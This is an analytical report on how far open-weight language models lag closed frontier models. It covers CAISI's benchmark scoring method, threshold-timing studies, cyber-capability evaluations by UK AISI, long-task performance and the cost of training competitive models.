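CAISI also combines many benchmarks into one score, using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. Students' percentages aren't comparable if they take different mixtures of easy and hard questions, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

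In CAISI's version, model *i* has a capability θᵢ and task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

When capability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. It approaches one as capability rises above difficulty, and zero as it falls below.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that model *i* solves task *j* are

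pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)

If we divide one model's odds by another's, the difficulty cancels and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The stronger model's odds are therefore the same multiple of the weaker model's on every task.

CAISI scores capability in points, and every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task about 14 times as high, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and V4 Pro's are about 1/14, which is a success rate of about 7%.

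| GPT-5.5's success rate on a task | V4 Pro's success rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

On easy tasks an adopter might hardly notice the difference, while on moderately hard ones V4 Pro usually fails where GPT-5.5 often succeeds.

Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the difference is between about 420 and 500 points, so the factor is between about 11 and 18. The margin is wider for models with fewer test results. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3's score has a wider confidence interval than the others because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

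### Why DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed by six months

According to DeepSeek's results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released 78 and 50 days earlier. CAISI's results put it level with GPT-5, released in August 2025. The percentage of tasks solved on each of CAISI's nine benchmarks helps explain the disagreement.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
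|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition maths | 100 | 92 | 97 |
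| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and is close to it in science. It is far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which are in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI chose its tests before it had any results, so it didn't pick these three because V4 Pro did badly on them.

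The measured lag also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and divides each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. If only these nine benchmarks counted, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 would each get a fifth of the total weight and PortBench a tenth, so the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed most would carry half. Weighting all nine equally would reduce their share to a third and probably shorten the measured lag. CAISI's actual calculation is more complicated because it also includes older benchmarks.

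The lag is longer in some fields than in others, so any overall figure depends on how the fields are weighted. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the lag for hacking alone. No weighting is neutral, and the right one depends on the adopter's own work.

### Objections to CAISI's result

Researchers who measure the lag in other ways object that CAISI's results are hard to combine with anyone else's. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 reports about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, but CAISI reports 63% and 79%. CAISI averages the scores differently, and it says its SWE-Bench figures also tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Readers therefore can't safely compare CAISI's figure for V4 Pro with other evaluators' figures for closed models. This doesn't undermine comparisons within CAISI's own table, where both closed models also score below their official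 ARC-AGI-2 results.

More fundamentally, the formula assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so it predicts that a model with a higher score will do better on every task. Yet V4 Pro outperformed Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks despite an overall score 199 points lower. The margins were only one to five percentage points, so chance may explain some of them. Still, V4 Pro was much closer to the frontier in mathematics than in abstract reasoning, a difference that a single score can't show.

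CAISI also keeps PortBench private, which stops developers from training on the questions but means outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking benchmark from a subset of its tasks, although that benchmark has a large influence on the result.

CAISI's headline comparison is between Chinese and American models, not open and closed ones. American developers publish some open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its strongest models private. If a Chinese company released an excellent closed model, CAISI's lag would fall, but an adopter that needed downloadable weights would be no better off. The distinction has made little difference to recent results. Repeating the analysis of score-threshold timing with only Chinese open models gave almost the same lag back to July 2024 and a noticeably longer one for earlier dates.

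CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open model, level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The two CAISI results suggest that the best open model advanced from GPT-5's level to GPT-5.2's in the 53 days between V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, an advance that took closed models four months.

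The scores on individual benchmarks make such a large advance doubtful. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of SWE-Bench tasks, compared with 74% for V4 Pro, and scored slightly lower than V4 Pro on PortBench. Its largest lead on any shared benchmark was seven percentage points, in hacking. Between the two assessments, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest benchmarks, and added a hacking benchmark. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change in benchmarks.

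### Timing when models cross a score

Another method measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of combining benchmarks into one index. Researchers set thresholds for each one, usually at every five percentage points. The time from when a closed model first crosses a threshold to when an open model first does is one measurement of the lag, dated to the open model's release.

The researchers applied this method to 17 benchmarks in 2026 and collected about 110 measurements. Nine of the benchmarks have public questions. Eight are private, though a few have had some outside exposure. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

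The method needs a test history without important gaps. If nobody tested the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, the method overstates the lag. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether each pair of models was plausibly the first to cross, and they rejected thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the answer. They overruled some of its decisions, in each case to include a measurement it had rejected.

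A sudden jump by an open model creates another complication, because the average lag can overstate how far behind the model is. If closed models reach 20% on a benchmark in January, 30% in June and 40% in September, and an open model jumps from 15% to 41% in December, it passes all three scores at once, with lags of 11, 6 and 3 months. The average is almost seven months, although closed models reached 40% only three months earlier. In the real data, Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2 even though the model as a whole was less than ten months behind.

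This can make the threshold method give a longer lag than Epoch AI's. But Epoch AI's average also includes the days between open releases, when the lag grows by a day every day, while the threshold method measures the lag only when a new open model arrives. That difference raises Epoch AI's figure relative to the threshold method's. The two figures would differ somewhat even if both methods used the same tests.

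### Training towards the tests

The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that developers of open models gain more from public tests than closed developers do. They may have failed to remove test questions from their training data, or repeatedly adjusted their models until the public scores rose. Either would raise a model's score more than it improved the model's other work. If so, public benchmarks make the lag look too short, which Epoch AI lists among the limitations of its estimate.

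The evidence isn't conclusive, because private tests also tend to cover different skills. In the threshold study, open models were furthest behind on reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the lag there could come from the secrecy of the questions or a real weakness in reasoning. CAISI's results are also ambiguous. V4 Pro did badly on two tests whose questions DeepSeek couldn't read, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but it also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

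Closed developers may also have had an advantage on some private tests. OpenAI has had access to material from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and testing closed models on ARC-AGI through their developers' APIs sends those companies the questions. If this raised closed models' scores, they would appear to reach a given level earlier than they really did, and the lag would look longer than it is.

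Lags on real work could be longer than even private tests suggest, because companies with many business customers learn from how people use their products and may focus less on tasks that resemble benchmarks. This is plausible, but the threshold study presents it as speculation.

Old tests also distort comparisons. The best models now solve nearly all the school mathematics problems in CAISI's set, so those problems can't show how far apart the models are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues against using one fixed set of benchmarks for every generation of models. But changing the tests makes results harder to compare over time, as CAISI's two assessments show.

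### Errors in running the tests

An open model can score badly because it was set up incorrectly. People who run private benchmarks often rent open models from outside hosting companies that promise not to store the questions. Faults in a host's software can make the model slightly worse, and testers may not notice. That would lengthen the measured lag, especially on private tests.

CAISI avoided this problem by running the weights on cloud servers it controlled, and it checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It still found a lag of eight months, so bad hosting can't fully explain why open models do worse on unfamiliar tests.

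The prompt also affects scores. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its mathematics answers. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. On a test where the leading models are only a few points apart, a difference that large could reverse their order.

Testers must also decide how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) a model may read and write. CAISI sets the same limit for every model on a given task. Developers can allow more, and thezvi noted that Moonshot's published scores for Kimi K3 all used maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than the leading closed models use in similar tests. An adopter with a limited budget might therefore get less out of K3 than its scores suggest.

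In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do. But ordinary customers get the version with safeguards, which may refuse some of the hacking tasks that CAISI's version completed, so the practical difference from an open model could be smaller for them.

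### Lucky scores and missing models

Benchmark scores contain some luck, and any method that looks for the first model to reach a level tends to select lucky ones. Suppose a model's true success rate is 48%, its measured score typically varies by three points, and the threshold is 50%. The model has about a 25% chance of crossing the threshold. If testers try four equally good models, the chance that at least one crosses is about 69%. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross early, which makes the lag look longer.

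Missing models can make the estimated lag too short or too long. Epoch AI's table has no ECI score for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released on 1 August 2025. If it would have scored above 151.6, Kimi K2.6 was 8.6 months behind at release rather than five. The table has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro either. If V4 Pro was as good as Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's results implied, including it would have shortened the lag in late April to about two and a half months.

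Unreleased models can only make the measured lag too short, because outside testers start counting from a closed model's release.

### How a small difference in score becomes several months

Much of the difference between the five-month and eight-month estimates comes from a period when closed models barely improved. GPT-5 reached an ECI score of 150.0 on 7 August 2025. GPT-5 Pro added only 0.2 points in October, and no closed model in Epoch AI's table scored higher until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November.

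Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, just above this plateau, so its lag is counted from November and was five months at release. CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, at the start of the plateau, so its lag is counted from August and was about eight and a half months. If CAISI's placement is right, V4 Pro would have scored about 150 on the ECI. The two open models came out four days apart and would differ by only 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error for K2.6 alone.

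The score gap exaggerates the difference much less than the lag does. K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in the same week, and a model at GPT-5's level would be 9.4 points behind. An adopter choosing between two such models would learn more from comparing those gaps, or from testing both models on its own work, than from the three-and-a-half-month difference in their lags.

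## How the lag has changed, and where it is longest

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was three months behind in December 2026. Most of that drop had happened by early 2025, and later measurements differ on whether the lag has kept shrinking. The lag also varies with the kind of work, and some tests show that it is longer on jobs that take many hours than on short questions.

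### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta released the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. TIME reported that open models had taken about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and that Ben Cottier of Epoch AI put the general lag at about a year. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* lists Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4.

Raschka gives the same Llama model a lag of only 71 days. Epoch AI counted forward from GPT-4's release, while Raschka counted back from Llama's to 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

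Closed models had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Cloutier and colleagues of the research firm SemiAnalysis say OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. As a result, an open model that scores just below GPT-4 is 16 months behind, but a slightly higher score may reduce the lag to two months. Raschka's chart also starts in May 2024, so the 71 days would be too short if an earlier closed model had already reached Llama's score.

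The next table gives Raschka's lag for five models on the day their weights became public. Raschka names the closed models that matched K3.1 Pro and Ergo, and the other three matches are inferred from release dates. The entry for K3 assumes that Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, the deadline it had set.

| Open model | Weights published | Lag that day | First closed model at that score |
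|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |

In December, Ergo was the best American open-weight model, and it trailed the frontier by 175 days. Open models as a whole had not fallen further behind, because K3.1 Pro scored 14 points higher than Ergo and had already been available for four weeks. But an adopter whose rules exclude Chinese models was about six months behind the frontier instead of three.

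A fixed model's lag grows by a day every day. K3 was 194 days behind on 3 November, the day before the weights of its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out. An adopter who switched the next day cut its lag by two thirds, to 64 days, but by 3 December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) covers more of the period between R1 and K3. It uses a different index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis, and includes only the 23 of 324 open models that beat every earlier open model. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. The earliest figures are less reliable because the index uses tests hard enough for today's models, and old models score too low on them to be ranked accurately.

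### How long open models took to catch up in each era

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras. In the first, developers mainly made models larger. The second began with o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, and the third with models that could work reliably as agents. For each era, they chose four benchmarks that people cared about at the time. They set the best score on each to 100, scaled the other scores to match, and averaged the four results.

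They then measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. The 17 months in the first row was calculated from release dates; GPT-3.5 Turbo came out in March 2023.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
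| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era. But three eras are very little evidence for a rule, and the last halving depends on which closed model we choose. With Opus 4.5 the time fell by 44%, but with GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the researchers' own benchmarks, it fell by only 29%.

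The measured lag also depends on the benchmarks used. On Raschka's index, the original R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days. On the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, R1 started 12.1 points behind, and open models did not catch up until the updated R1-0528, which took twice as long.

Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the frontier, because newer leading models have come out by then. Leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. At these rates, closed developers released about 2.4 models in the time open models took to catch up in the first era, 2.2 in the second and between 2.9 and 3.7 in the third. Open models caught up in fewer months, but the number of closed releases in that time did not fall overall. Each release may have been a smaller step than before, so this doesn't prove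 that open models lost ground.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that closed developers' delay between training and releasing a model isn't new. They are responding to the possible objection that these developers now spend longer on safety testing, which would make open models look quicker. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Even if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited only about 114 days before releasing Fable.

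A better reason for caution is that the researchers still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 outscored it on their combined benchmarks. They attributed this preference partly to Anthropic's software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

### The trend line that reached zero

Dborin's trend line, published in June 2026, projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days for that date. That is a large miss, though not an exact test of the forecast, because Raschka used a newer index than Dborin did.

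Dborin's flat average over 18 benchmarks was already a reason to doubt the trend line. Much of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other measures it had risen moderately. The coding lag was already so short that it couldn't fall much further unless open models took the lead.

A trend line also depends heavily on its starting point. If we draw a straight line from DeepSeek V3's 9.8 months to GLM-5.2's 3.4 and extend it, the lag reaches zero in March 2027. A line through Raschka's figures for R1 and K3 reaches zero in September 2030. If we start with Llama 3.1 405B instead of R1, the line slopes upwards and never reaches zero.

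### Closer than in 2024, with no clear direction since

There is fairly good evidence that open models have gained on closed ones since 2024. Epoch AI's estimate of a year, the long lag for DeepSeek V3 and the SemiAnalysis comparison all support this. Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama is the exception, but the plateau after GPT-4 can explain it.

The evidence is mixed on how the lag has changed since R1's release in January 2025. On Raschka's index, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI's general estimate was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but the two figures cover very different periods. In the study that timed score thresholds, the lag was shortest around R1's release and has grown since.

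These results are consistent with the lag slowly narrowing or slowly widening, but they make a steady decline towards zero unlikely. An adopter planning for 2027 could reasonably assume a lag of three to six months on general tests and a longer one on unfamiliar work, since open models do worse on private tests.

### Hacking

Governments have measured the lag in hacking more carefully than in most fields, because open models can give anyone the skills to attack computer systems. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

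The UK's AI Security Institute tested two open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first part of the testing used 70 short tasks. A technically trained person with little security experience could do eighteen of them, and eight required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

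At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which had come out four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

In the second part, the models had to attack a simulated company network without human help. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier even when it was new.

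AISI gives less weight to the network results because they come from fewer tests. It also thinks its results slightly understate the open models' ability, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. The open models were cheaper to run, at $46 for a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with either Opus model. Lower prices make it easier to repeat attempts, which helps if a model sometimes succeeds but not if it always gets stuck in the same place.

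In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had finished in six and seven. On a separate set of 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on those tasks, whereas the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

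This assessment shows a large gap between K3 and the frontier in a field where closed models had just improved sharply. The agencies call it preliminary, and it doesn't give the lag in months. Some of the largest jumps AISI had observed came in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its estimate couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat them.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the next important open model. Barry found that it scored on Epoch AI's hacking index where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart compare it with models from "6-7 months ago", which suggests that the months are counted back from October. If so, about a month and a half of the lag came after Z.ai's planned release of the weights at the end of August, and the lag at release was closer to five months.

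In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also likened the model's hacking ability to that of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had announced five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but its comparison fits Epoch AI's result.

K3.1 Pro then matched Mythos 5, a closed model that dates from June, after the April jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro was therefore four to five months behind when its weights came out, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

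| Evaluator | Open model | Kind of test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal hacking tests | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | 5 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | almost 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | 4 to 5 |

In hacking, open models narrowed the gap with frontier models between 2025 and mid-2026 and have roughly held their position since. The lag in hacking can be shorter than in other fields. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind overall but four months behind in hacking.

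### Long tasks

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag is based on the length of tasks that models can complete, so it's a useful check on whether open models are especially far behind on long work. The task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. Open models have been doubling their task length faster, every 3.9 months, according to Mozilla.

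If both rates continued, open models' faster doubling would close the present gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months. This is another straight-line forecast, with the same weakness as Dborin's, and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified version of METR's. Still, the estimate shows that the lag on long tasks needn't be much longer than Epoch AI's four months on general tests.

Other evidence suggests a bigger gap. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and found it close to the leading closed models on short questions but well behind them on agentic work. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

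| Test | What it involves | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 79 | 87 | 84 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | 82 | 92 | 93 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 67 | 63 | 56 |
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 67 | 66 | 51 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 47 | 74 | 40 |

Opus 4 was more than five months old when K2 Thinking came out. K2 Thinking scored higher than Opus 4 in science and mathematics but lower on all three agentic tests. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so a comparison with closed models in general might show a weaker contrast.

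The usual explanation for such results is that small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a closed model gets each step right 99% of the time and an open model 98% of the time. They look almost the same on a one-step question, but on a 100-step task where every step has to be right, the closed model succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the open model only 13% (0.98^100).

This explains a larger score gap but not a longer lag. If closed models were at 98% four months ago, they too would have completed the 100-step job only 13% of the time, and the open model would be four months behind on both the short question and the long job.

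If the lag itself is longer, open models must be weaker at something that short questions don't test. They may be worse at keeping track of a lot of text. When a test required models to find several facts scattered through a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%, according to Mozilla. They may also be worse at planning and recovering from mistakes. Developers can teach these skills with reinforcement learning, but practising on a job that lasts hours takes far more computing power than practising on a short question, so followers may start this training later.

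GLM-5.2's attempts on the simulated network fit this explanation. It kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, but AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Only the second problem would suggest that GLM-5.2 would also stall on long tasks in other fields.

### Professional work, spatial reasoning and smaller computers

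In Mozilla's comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models, the gap varied by task. K3 led in building website interfaces when it was released, and it scored 88.3 on a test of agents working in a computer terminal, compared with 88.8 for an OpenAI model. But on professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead, which means that graders would prefer Fable's work to K3's about 63% of the time.

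Open models also lag further behind in spatial reasoning. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

An adopter's own hardware can add to the lag, since the largest open models don't fit on an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier of up to a year earlier. In Mozilla's figures for August 2026, the best model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one for a single graphics chip was 23 points below. The lag for K3.1 Pro is therefore of little use to an adopter with one chip, who needs the lag for models that chip can run.

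### When developers choose the gap

Moonshot made K3.1 Pro worse at hacking on purpose. The model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Such training can improve a model's hacking along with its coding. To limit this, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and the reinforcement learning exercises, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

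Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this version solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's in-house test of exploiting software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the released model still did far better than K3, which had solved 33.3%.

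K3.1 Pro seems to have kept its general coding ability. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a percentage point below Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%.

Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would push the limit of hacking ability any further, and the scores on its in-house test are consistent with that aim. The version it released scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open model that was already available and scored 85.7%. The version without cuts scored higher than V4.1-Flash, so it would have been the stronger open model if Moonshot had released it.

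Part of K3.1 Pro's lag in hacking is therefore Moonshot's choice, and the company could reverse it in a later release. We can infer little from a deliberate lag about how quickly open models can catch up, because the developer had already built something better. Adopters still get the weaker version, including security teams that want a model to test their own software.

Developers can also delay a release deliberately. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The decision added two weeks to the lag for adopters that needed the weights, although it didn't change what Z.ai could build.

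## What it costs to build a competitive model independently

An organisation that doesn't want Moonshot or Z.ai to decide when it gets its next model could train one from scratch. The final training run for a good open model costs roughly $10 million in rented chips. The research behind that run costs several times as much, and an organisation that wants a new model every few months has to keep paying for research.

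### The price of one training run

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert this count into dollars with a formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chip reaches in practice, usually well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

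Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H800 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation, it performs about 8.9 × 10^17 operations in an hour, so the training run would take about 4.7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $9.4 million. A builder with 2,000 chips would need a little over three months to finish it.

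Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though it marks this figure as speculative. Under the same assumptions, that much compute would require 74 million chip-hours and cost about $150 million. The run would take two months on 50,000 chips.

Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in pretraining is between 15% and 35% and that a chip-hour costs between $1.50 and $3.00. Under these assumptions, V3.2's run cost between $5 million and $24 million, and GPT-5's cost between about $80 million and $370 million.

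Even the larger run is small compared with the computing power of the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800. If a single run could use all those chips at 25% utilisation, training V3.2 would take less than three hours and training GPT-5 less than two days.

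### What the simple calculation hides

Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because the model has to write out long attempts before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If a tenth of V3.2's operations were reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, the run would cost $13.2 million instead of $9.4 million, and that tenth would account for more than a third of the total.

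Some developers save money by training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster for chips to process. Denain and Wu therefore use a higher peak speed for models trained this way. At that speed, V3.2's run would cost $6.2 million. But Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% that year. At $2.60 an hour, the original $9.4 million estimate rises to $12.3 million.

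The FLOP count can also leave out some of the compute. Epoch AI's totals cover pretraining and fine-tuning, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that developers also use a lot of compute to generate synthetic data (training text written by other models), which simple counts often omit.

Finally, DeepSeek spent only part of the $9.4 million on V3.2 itself. Epoch AI's figure includes pretraining the base model, which DeepSeek had done about a year earlier. DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 uses the same base, and its estimated training compute of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP is almost as much as V3.2's. A newcomer has no earlier base model to build on, so it must pay for all of the training.

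### Research costs several times as much as the final run

Before the final training run, a company tests ideas on small models, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Outsiders can rarely tell how much this costs. But in January 2026, the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax went public and had to disclose their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated cost of each company's final runs, and added an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

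| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Dividing the cost of a run by one of these shares gives a rough cost for the whole programme, including the run itself.

| Final run | At MiniMax's share | At Z.ai's share | At OpenAI's share |
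|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, $9.4 million | $42 million | $77 million | $98 million |
| GPT-5, $148 million | $660 million | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Denain and Wu describe the error bars on these shares as wide but give a range only for MiniMax without its video models. That share is 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Applied to V3.2, the interval gives a programme cost of $40 million to $150 million. That range may be somewhat too high, because Denain and Wu removed the cost of training the video models but couldn't remove the cost of the research that went into them.

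Z.ai's true share, by contrast, is probably lower than 12.3%, because its disclosed spending covers services bought from other companies but not research on its own hardware. A lower share would make the programme more expensive.

It is also hard to match a year's research to particular models. Some of Z.ai's experiments were for models it had yet to train, and a builder that wanted only one model could skip those. But Z.ai also benefited from its experiments in earlier years, which a newcomer would have to repeat or learn about from someone else. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need less experimentation because they can copy what works, which fits MiniMax's share but not Z.ai's.

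### Engineers, data and practice tasks

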